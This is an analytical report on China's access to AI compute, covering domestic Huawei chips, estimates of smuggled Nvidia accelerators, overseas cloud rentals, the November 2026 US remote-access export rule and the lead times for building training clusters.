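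LongCat 2.0 is still well short of the frontier. It performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times as many as LongCat 2.0. Meituan showed that it could coordinate tens of thousands of Chinese chips for a month. For a frontier run, it would have to coordinate many more chips or keep them working for much longer.

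DeepSeek provides weaker evidence. It optimized V4, released in preview in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that it had used them for some of the training. That could mean only the later stages, in which a model practices tasks or generates data, and not the initial training on large amounts of text. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could handle much of that later work, but does not find that DeepSeek used them for the initial training.

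DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, according to Epoch. It went back to Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the problem had delayed a launch planned for May, so the delay was at least three months.

The main software problem is CANN, which developers use to program Huawei's chips, as they use CUDA for Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman describe developers' complaints about bugs, crashes and poor documentation. A rival with code written for other chips would have to adapt it to CANN. Chinese labs now treat this work as normal, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* includes the engineering time spent adapting models in the cost of using domestic chips.

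Some companies are trying to reduce the work of rewriting code for Chinese chips. Z.AI completed its purchase of XCore Sigma, which makes software for running models on different Chinese chips, the day after Bloomberg's report about Z.AI's data center, according to 钛媒体's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购*. A rival could start adapting its code on a few hundred Ascends while it waited for the rest. The rewriting would then delay the model only if it took longer than the remaining chips took to arrive.

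Failures during the run are harder to avoid. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes useful progress 40% to 75% of the time and loses the rest to stoppages, restarts and communication delays. A run like LongCat's would take about 20 days without these losses, 27 days at 75% and 51 days at 40%. A run that takes three months at 75% would take almost six months at 40%.

The chips also train more slowly than their H100e figures suggest. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 trains as fast as eight to ten Ascend 950DTs, although its rated speed is only about five times that of a 950DT. A 950DT cluster rated at 1.2 million H100e would therefore train about as fast as 600,000 to 750,000 H100e of Nvidia chips. These estimates come from a model of the hardware, not from measurements of a frontier run.

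By the same model, a training run as large as Grok 4's would need about 570,000 950DT chips running for 90 days. The plausible range is wide, from about 380,000 to 1.7 million, mostly because nobody knows how reliably such a cluster would run. Epoch expects Huawei to make 320,000 of them this year for all its customers. A Chinese rival could also use 910Cs or train for longer, but it would still need a large part of the country's best chips to reproduce a 2025 model.

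## How much smuggled accelerators add

Smugglers moved about 480,000 H100e of restricted accelerators into China in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A buyer who got a quarter of that flow could fill the smallest reference cluster in ten months, but would need ten years to fill a cluster of 1.2 million H100e.

The flow of smuggled chips is more than half as large as Huawei's output this year, and it may be about as useful for training. The smuggled chips are mostly Nvidia's, so they run code that Chinese developers already have. If Cunningham's estimate of slower training on one Ascend model applies to all Ascend models, Huawei's 880,000 H100e would train about as fast as roughly 440,000 to 550,000 H100e of Nvidia chips.

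The estimate of 480,000 is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 189,000 to 1.3 million. Smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers start with the cases that became public and guess how many didn't. The estimate covers only chips physically smuggled into China, not licensed H200s or chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

### The cases that became public

Epoch began with a list of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

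The larger case involves people linked to Supermicro, a US company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. Epoch converts the $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors have specified only $510 million of servers that reached China but say that most of the orders went there, so Epoch assumes that between half and all of the servers arrived.

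Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the other large case. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e. Chips missing in Malaysia aren't necessarily in China, so Epoch allows for anywhere from none to all of them being there.

### From allegations to a total

Epoch's first method discounts the allegations for errors and then scales them up for cases that nobody detected:

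smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

The middle of each range gives a rough answer. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the chips in the smaller cases come to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

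| Share of smuggling detected | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch's best guess is 25%. Its full simulation gave a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch bases its 25% detection rate for chip smuggling partly on rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illegal trade because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The study also gives two different uncertainty ranges, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note.

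### Counting from inside China

Epoch's second method is based on the sellers. China doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the US restricts, so dealers advertise them fairly openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them.

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

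For example, 75 sellers that each sold 2,000 chips a year would sell 150,000 a year together. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so total smuggling would be about 183,000 chips. Its final estimate for 2024, which also uses the first method, is 169,000 chips.

The weak point is the number of chips per seller, for which Epoch mostly uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 a year. Dealers may exaggerate their stock to attract customers, and a chip that one dealer sells to another could be counted twice. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

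Epoch blended the two results, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. The blend has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The blend is higher because both simulations produced some very large totals, and averaging their results raises the median. So the evidence supports a figure around 550,000 about as well as 660,000.

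The two methods give fairly similar results, but they share some evidence. Several smugglers appear in both sets of cases. The Financial Times also reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in China between April and July 2025, and some of those chips may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

### Comparison with other estimates

Epoch's seller method builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure and added its own estimate for 2025. The table gives all three in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

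| | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows don't add up exactly because Epoch assumed about a third of CNAS's chips were older A100s when converting them to H100e, while ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e.

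ChinaTalk and Epoch disagree less about the number of smuggled chips than about their type. ChinaTalk estimates that 216,000 were smuggled in 2025, and Epoch estimates 280,000. Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwells, each equal to about 2.5 H100s.

A single case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100e, after the Supermicro charges became public. Another case of that size would probably raise all the estimates again.

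### How long a buyer would wait

Epoch's figure for 2025 works out at 40,000 H100e a month.

| Cluster | Buyer gets the whole flow | Buyer gets a quarter | A quarter, using Epoch's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 2.5 months | 10 months | 4–25 months |
| 300,000 H100e | 7.5 months | 2.5 years | 1–6 years |
| 1,200,000 H100e | 2.5 years | 10 years | 4–25 years |

For the smallest cluster, this is only a few months longer than the 4 to 7 months a newcomer outside China would wait for an ordinary Nvidia order. The gap is much wider for larger clusters, because smugglers can't increase deliveries the way Nvidia can.

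A quarter of the flow is a lot for one buyer, since many Chinese companies want these chips, but it isn't impossible. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China in April and May 2025 would equal about 29,000 H100e at the average price in the Supermicro case. A customer who received all of that scheme's servers at the same rate could have filled the smallest cluster in about seven months. But prosecutors say the servers went through a network of brokers, which suggests several customers.

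The Chinese government could also pool smuggled chips already in the country. By Epoch's median estimate, the stock of these chips at the end of 2025 would fill a little more than half of a 1.2 million H100e cluster. Pooling them would be at least as hard as pooling China's other chips.

### Can smuggled chips form one large cluster?

The waits above assume that every H100e is equally useful wherever it comes from, but a buyer would have to assemble the cluster from many small purchases. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers who stated how much stock they had, those selling complete servers had about 1,200 chips on average, and those selling separate cards had about 400. One of the largest orders in Epoch's data was for 4,800 chips. To collect 100,000 H100s, a buyer would need 21 orders of that size or about 83 average server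 listings.

Big smuggling schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. If so, much of the undetected smuggling that Epoch includes in its estimate consists of small lots, which are the least useful for assembling a frontier-scale cluster.

The chips would also be a mix of models. A buyer who accepted only Blackwells could draw on about 29,000 H100e a month, by Epoch's figures. With a quarter of those, the smallest cluster would take 14 months to assemble instead of 10. Accepting every model would be quicker, but the mix would slow training.

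Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the official price. At that markup, the servers and network for the smallest cluster would cost roughly $3.3–4.4 billion instead of $2.2 billion. A large company could pay this, and a government certainly could. For 1.2 million H100e, the cost would be about $40–53 billion, but a buyer would exhaust the supply of chips long before running out of money.

Repairs are a more serious problem. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems and calls them "a recipe for failure" (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Nvidia wants to discourage such purchases, but large clusters do break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop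 about every half hour.

Chinese engineers can do some of this work themselves. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms specialized in repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and that one could fix up to 500 a month. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers outside Nvidia can keep a large cluster running. A careful buyer would keep spare servers, which requires more chips.

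The smuggled clusters reported so far are much smaller than a frontier run needs. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence for the underlying claims. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Even 8,000 Blackwells would equal only 20,000 H100s, a fifth of the smallest reference cluster.

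Bloomberg found in July 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centers in China's western deserts, most of them at one site, but it found no sign that they had obtained that many. Two former Biden administration officials thought there were about 25,000 restricted chips in all of China, which is far below CNAS's median estimate but within its range.

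Even scattered in small groups, smuggled chips can serve customers or run experiments, which frees a rival's other chips for training.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026, ten days after Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained the company had complied with export controls.

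Prosecutions have increased. In November the US Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars of chips. In October, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty to four counts. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Also in October, US authorities arrested the head of a California technology company over $300 million of servers (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

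In July, Singapore charged four firms with false representation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Three of them belong to the Aperia group, which accounts for 10,000 of the chips on Epoch's list. On 13 November, Singapore charged a fifth person in its investigation, over 917 servers (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026)), which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server.

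The Megaspeed investigation has taken much longer. The Commerce Department began it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List until 23 November 2026. US suppliers now need a license to sell to them and will usually be refused one. According to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026), listed companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates.

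The listing doesn't establish whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any took place. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. A credible audit would remove one of the biggest uncertainties in Epoch's estimate.

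These cases probably reduced the flow in 2026, though the detection rate limits the possible reduction. If investigators detected 25% of smuggling and stopped all of what they detected, the remaining flow would be 30,000 H100e a month instead of 40,000. A buyer who received a quarter of the remaining flow would need 13 months to assemble the smallest cluster. At a detection rate of 80%, only 8,000 H100e a month would remain, and the same buyer would need more than four years.

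Smugglers also have strong reasons to replace the lost supply. Epoch thinks smuggling grew in 2025 partly because the US had banned the H20. Nvidia has now stopped selling licensed H200s to China, where in October an H200 already sold for more than double the usual price.

Criminal cases usually come too late to stop a particular training run. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and they brought charges 29 months later. In that time, a buyer could have received chips, trained a model and kept the weights. Sellers' own checks can work sooner. In October 2023 a group allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and that a second order for 500 servers also failed.

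BIS, which enforces export controls, had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, which would double the export-control workforce. Commerce also plans to require licenses for advanced chips sent to five more countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)).

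### Chips that report their location

Most current checks depend on paperwork and occasional inspections. In the Supermicro case, Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during an inspection in December 2025, after the servers had gone to China. A chip that regularly reported its location could reveal a diversion much sooner.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it will require cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it gave no start date. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate that location checks like this can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which would normally be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. Coverage is a bigger limitation, because the tool covers about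 100,000 GPUs, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips this year alone.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has not yet passed the package.

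The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's plan for its own software makes Foster's account more believable.

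The Chip Security Act might change little for a rival that starts now. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require checks on exported chips, and lets it choose periodic audits instead of electronic tracking. If the final version keeps that deadline and becomes law this month, smugglers could have until December 2027 before every new export must be checked. Chips already in China would probably stay there.

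## How much computing Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best accelerators in other countries instead of smuggling them into China. By early 2026 they were probably renting 0.7 to 1 million H100e, at least as much as smugglers had brought into China. But since 19 November 2026, supplying Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100e from a foreign data center has generally required a US license, so a Chinese rival that starts now can't count on renting a frontier-scale cluster. Companies with existing leases can probably keep using the accelerators until at least mid-February.

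### Why renting was legal

US export controls depended on a chip's location and owner, not on who used it over the internet. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that couldn't import Blackwell chips could therefore train a model on thousands of them in Malaysia and download the weights.

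Chinese companies could not freely own advanced chips abroad, so they needed a foreign company to buy the chips and rent them out. The license requirement for these chips applies to companies headquartered in China, whatever country they operate in, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS could have stopped these rentals earlier by attaching conditions to chip exports. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suggests that it held off partly because the rentals earned money for American companies, gave Washington a view of what Chinese developers were doing, and left it with a threat to use later.

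The Biden administration wrote a broader limit, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts the rule's import cap for most countries to about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027, not counting chips installed by approved cloud companies. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

### The main deals

The deals below all involve Blackwell accelerators, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

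| Chinese customer | Provider and location | Chips | H100e | Cost | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 | about $100 million for the servers | November 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | $1.2 billion for the contract | December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | more than $2.5 billion for the servers | March 2026 |

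INF Tech is a Shanghai startup that used its chips for financial and scientific models. Tencent's contract works out to $80,000 per chip, enough to rent a B300 for two years at late-2025 market prices. Big customers usually get a discount, so the contract may cover closer to three years.

The Wall Street Journal described ByteDance's cluster as a plan for about 500 racks of 72 chips each. That would be nearly as large as the smallest reference cluster, but fewer racks may have been running when the rules changed.

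ByteDance also rents from Oracle in Johor, in southern Malaysia. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. By one forecast, their biggest shared cluster could reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or 625,000 H100e, which is two-fifths of Colossus 2.

Malaysia was preparing for much more. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 GW of data center capacity due to be built there within a few years. That would be enough for 2.2 to 3.6 million H100e at the efficiency of the two Colossus sites, though not all of it would have served Chinese companies.

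Renting gave Chinese companies quick access to new chips. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell systems in volume around the start of 2025, and within about a year both INF Tech and Tencent had arranged to use them. How long each customer waited between signing a contract and using the chips is less clear. A provider with a finished data hall could probably fill an order of ByteDance's size in four to seven months, the same time a newcomer buying 100,000 H100e would need. Importing the same capacity would take more than two years at the rate of the largest reported H200 deliveries.

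The customer also has to get its data to the chips. In March 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 4.8 petabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. Sending that much data would take 44 days at 10 gigabits per second. It would take less than five days at 100 gigabits per second, and a company that can afford a whole cluster can afford a link that fast.

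### Estimates of the total

Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the four largest American ones wouldn't tell ChinaTalk when it asked. The widest range comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published on 22 May. Its lower bound is 670,000 H100e, based on what journalists and companies have reported about particular rentals. Its upper bound is 9 million, which is everything King thinks was commercially available to rent:

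| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Without the capacity that US frontier labs use | 11 million |
| After sorting through the remaining smaller buyers | 9 million |

Chinese companies could be renting 9 million H100e only if nobody else rented any. King calls this figure outsized compared with what has been reported, and thinks the true number is likely near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. The total available to rent may also be smaller than 9 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which draws on the same kind of ownership data, notes that the big cloud companies rent out only part of their chips and use some of the rest to run their own products.

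ChinaTalk estimated the rentals with a simulation. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, with narrow ranges for projects like INF Tech's, where the number of chips is known, and wide ones for the large clusters in Southeast Asia. It added ranges for data centers in the US, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

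The multiplier is a guess, and the cluster in Johor is the largest source of uncertainty. At its full forecast size, that cluster would almost match King's lower bound by itself, so the total depends heavily on how much of it was running at the time. The two estimates also rely on much of the same reporting, so they don't confirm each other as well as independent counts would.

Still, 0.7–1 million H100e looks like a reasonable estimate of what Chinese firms rented abroad in early 2026. That would be 7–11% of the world's rentable pool and would add 37–56% to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China. King gives higher percentages for the increase, more than 60% and 80%, which imply a lower estimate of what China has at home.

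### Could they train on it?

ChinaTalk said that Chinese companies probably couldn't use the rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the signal delay between China and the data centers. A reader objected in the comments, and the reader has the better argument. During training, the chips exchange results with each other. The engineers in China only send instructions and check progress, so a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

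The same reader pointed out that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, though they would matter less to a rival reproducing a model from public text and code. The more serious problem is that the million H100e are spread over many sites and customers. Only the Johor cluster might be large enough for a run on 500,000 H100e.

### What the November rule requires

BIS released the new rule on 16 November and published it on 19 November. The rule's text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on the day of publication, with a 90-day period only for data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies. News reports differ on the effective date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the rule takes effect in 90 days, and Tang's *Trump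 administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says it took effect immediately on 16 November.

The new rule controls the chips, not the cloud service. BIS has always had firmer authority over hardware, while its power over a service depended on whether Americans were involved in selling it, as CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* explained. Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the requirement simply by not asking.

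"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. This is the same score that BIS uses to decide which chips to control:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 per GB200 = 300 GB200s

Four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would stay just under the limit. INF Tech's modest deal is nearly eight times the limit, Tencent's is about 50 times, and ByteDance's cluster with Aolani is about 120 times.

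BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing one big job among several buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources and balance work as a single system, even if only a digital connection joins them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, are exempt. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security.

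The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Oracle could therefore expand in Johor without this license, but it would still need the other license if the new chips were for ByteDance. Japan isn't on the list, so Datasection needs a license only if it supplies Chinese companies above the limit.

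### Chips already installed and leases already signed

A signed lease does not by itself protect the customer. What matters is whether the data center was already supplying the computing before 19 November:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New chips for a Chinese customer above the limit, even under an older contract | License before the chips ship |
| Installed chips that the provider wants to switch to such a customer | License before the switch |
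| Installed chips that were already serving such a customer | License within 90 days to continue, or "future export restrictions" |
| Chips already on their way on 19 November | Up to 30 days to arrive under the old rules, on certain conditions |

The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. What happens after that is less clear, because future export restrictions would mainly affect the provider's next order. BIS can't remotely switch off chips in Malaysia, so a provider that ignores the deadline could keep its Chinese customer but lose its supply of new American chips.

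Providers may face other penalties. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS already required a license for chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China, so it might argue that a cluster built for one Chinese tenant needed a license from the start. The provider could respond that BIS had said for 17 years that its rules did not cover cloud services.

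Under earlier BIS guidance, legitimate data centers did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. That guidance covered a different license requirement, so a provider with Chinese tenants can't rely on it after February.

### How much rented capacity will survive

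Most of the roughly 1 million H100e could legally remain in use through mid-February, which could be long enough to finish a large training run. Suppose a Chinese developer had 90,000 H100e running in Malaysia on 19 November and used them at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. It would complete the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 in 81 days, nine days before the deadline. At 30% of peak speed, the run would take 108 days, and the provider would have to decide whether to let it finish.

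After February, the outcome depends on licenses and on how much each provider needs new chips. BIS will review applications case by case, as it did for the H200, but it might be less generous this time. The administration wrote this rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, so a license for that purpose would be hard to justify. A license to serve ordinary customers seems more likely.

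Diplomacy could also affect the decisions. Tang reports that President Trump, discussing the delay in restricting Megaspeed, suggested that his commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Oracle depends on Nvidia's chips, so it would almost certainly stop serving ByteDance above the limit if it didn't have a license. It could probably find another tenant for a large cluster. A small provider that built a single site for a Chinese customer has less reason to comply. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, and a provider that doesn't plan to expand might prefer to keep collecting the rent. The rule is therefore likely to first remove the largest clusters, which are the ones a rival needs.

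The roughly 300 MW already left without tenants could hold 215,000 to 355,000 H100e, or 21–35% of ChinaTalk's estimate. But some of those data centers had planned to serve Chinese companies and had not yet started, so part of that capacity is lost future growth rather than computing the companies were already using.

Losing that growth may do more damage than losing a few existing leases. Even if Chinese tenants keep every lease, they can't add newer chips without a license, while the largest clusters elsewhere keep growing. An unlicensed Chinese rival also can't rent the large blocks of chips now on offer to other newcomers, because each is far above the limit.

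### Ways around the rule

The rule's biggest gap is in the US itself. The rule covers shipments to overseas data centers, but selling chips to an American company for use in the US isn't an export. Tan wrote in May that renting in the US was legal for Chinese companies and predicted that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage them to consider it. They have probably avoided it so far because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. A rival that had stolen its recipe from an American lab would be especially reluctant to upload it to an American data center.

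A Chinese developer could also hide its identity by renting through a shell company in another country and disguising its location online. BIS expects data centers to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but it already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips, and cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what customers run. Small rentals are easier to hide than large ones, because a provider about to install 40,000 Blackwells for an unknown company in Singapore has good reason to ask where the money comes from.

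Splitting the rental into pieces below the limit works badly for training. A rival would need at least 132 separate data centers to reach 100,000 H100e, and BIS would presumably count them as linked once they trained one model together. Separate small clusters could still take over other work now done on the company's chips in China.

The recommender exemption could help ByteDance in the same way. TikTok needs a lot of computing to choose videos, and its users are outside China, so ByteDance could do that work on rented chips and save its own for language models. It might also train a model on chips rented for recommendations, and the provider might not notice. But switching 90,000 H100e to training would be hard to hide for months, because a large training run uses the network and electricity in a distinctive pattern.

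Other governments will influence how well the rule works. BIS threatens import restrictions, tighter chip controls and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade ministry has said the country won't let itself be used to get around export controls. But Malaysia also wants data center investment, and the new licenses could send some of it elsewhere.

### Reactions and the bills in Congress

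The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This surprised export-control specialists. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The authorship could matter because BIS has to interpret and enforce details that others chose.

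Most of the arguments about the policy predate the rule. Supporters say it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its computing power to be rented. Critics, whose case Tan sets out, doubt that individual rentals are large enough to matter. They note that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adjust a frontier model but not train a new one. That is a fair point about INF Tech but not about ByteDance, whose plans in Malaysia were 16 times as large even without the Oracle cluster.

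Critics also argue that Washington can use this threat only once and that Beijing might retaliate. Retaliation is a real risk. In 2025 China answered an expansion of US export controls with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, which American weapons makers need. But Washington keeps some leverage under the rule, because BIS can approve or refuse each license and so can still offer access to rented chips in exchange for something else.

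A third objection is that restrictions will push data centers in Southeast Asia toward Chinese chips. That looks unlikely while Huawei has no AI chips to spare for export. The objection could become stronger around 2030 if Chinese production grows as fast as in Epoch's optimistic forecast.

Congress is considering a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the current version in 2025. It has passed the House but not the Senate, where an earlier version also stalled. The act would change the definition of an export to include remote access, so BIS could regulate the cloud service itself, including in American data centers. It would also allow civil and criminal penalties against companies that broke the rules. BIS would still have to write those rules, so the act would not immediately stop a Chinese company from renting in the US.

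The act would give the restrictions a more secure legal basis. The November rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can revise it without going through Congress. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for adding up linked data centers to be among the main topics of those comments. A higher threshold would make little difference to a rival unless BIS raised it enormously, because the smallest reference cluster is about 130 times the current limit.

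## Total lead times for three kinds of rival

A well-funded rival with no site would need six months to two and a half years to get 100,000 H100e running, and about two to three and a half years to match Colossus 2. One that already had a finished building with power could match Colossus 2 in 16 to 21 months. A state-backed Chinese lab could assemble the smallest reference cluster in 7 to 24 months, but at current supply rates it would need at least eight years to match Colossus 2, unless Beijing gave it a very large share of the country's chips.

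These totals are rough arithmetic based on the lead times in earlier sections, not published estimates. They all use the same formula:

total = longest of (chips, power, building) + installation and testing

Installation and testing take one month in the low estimates and three in the high ones. The earlier build times ran until a site started operating, so the ones here leave out installation to avoid counting it twice.

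### A buyer with no site

All figures are in months from the decision to build:

| Cluster | Chips | Power | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 4–7 | 5–27 | 5–19 | 6–30 |
| 300,000 H100e | 7–10 | 9–27 | 9–22 | 10–30 |
| 1,475,000 H100e | 15–18 | 22–39 | 22–39 | 23–42 |

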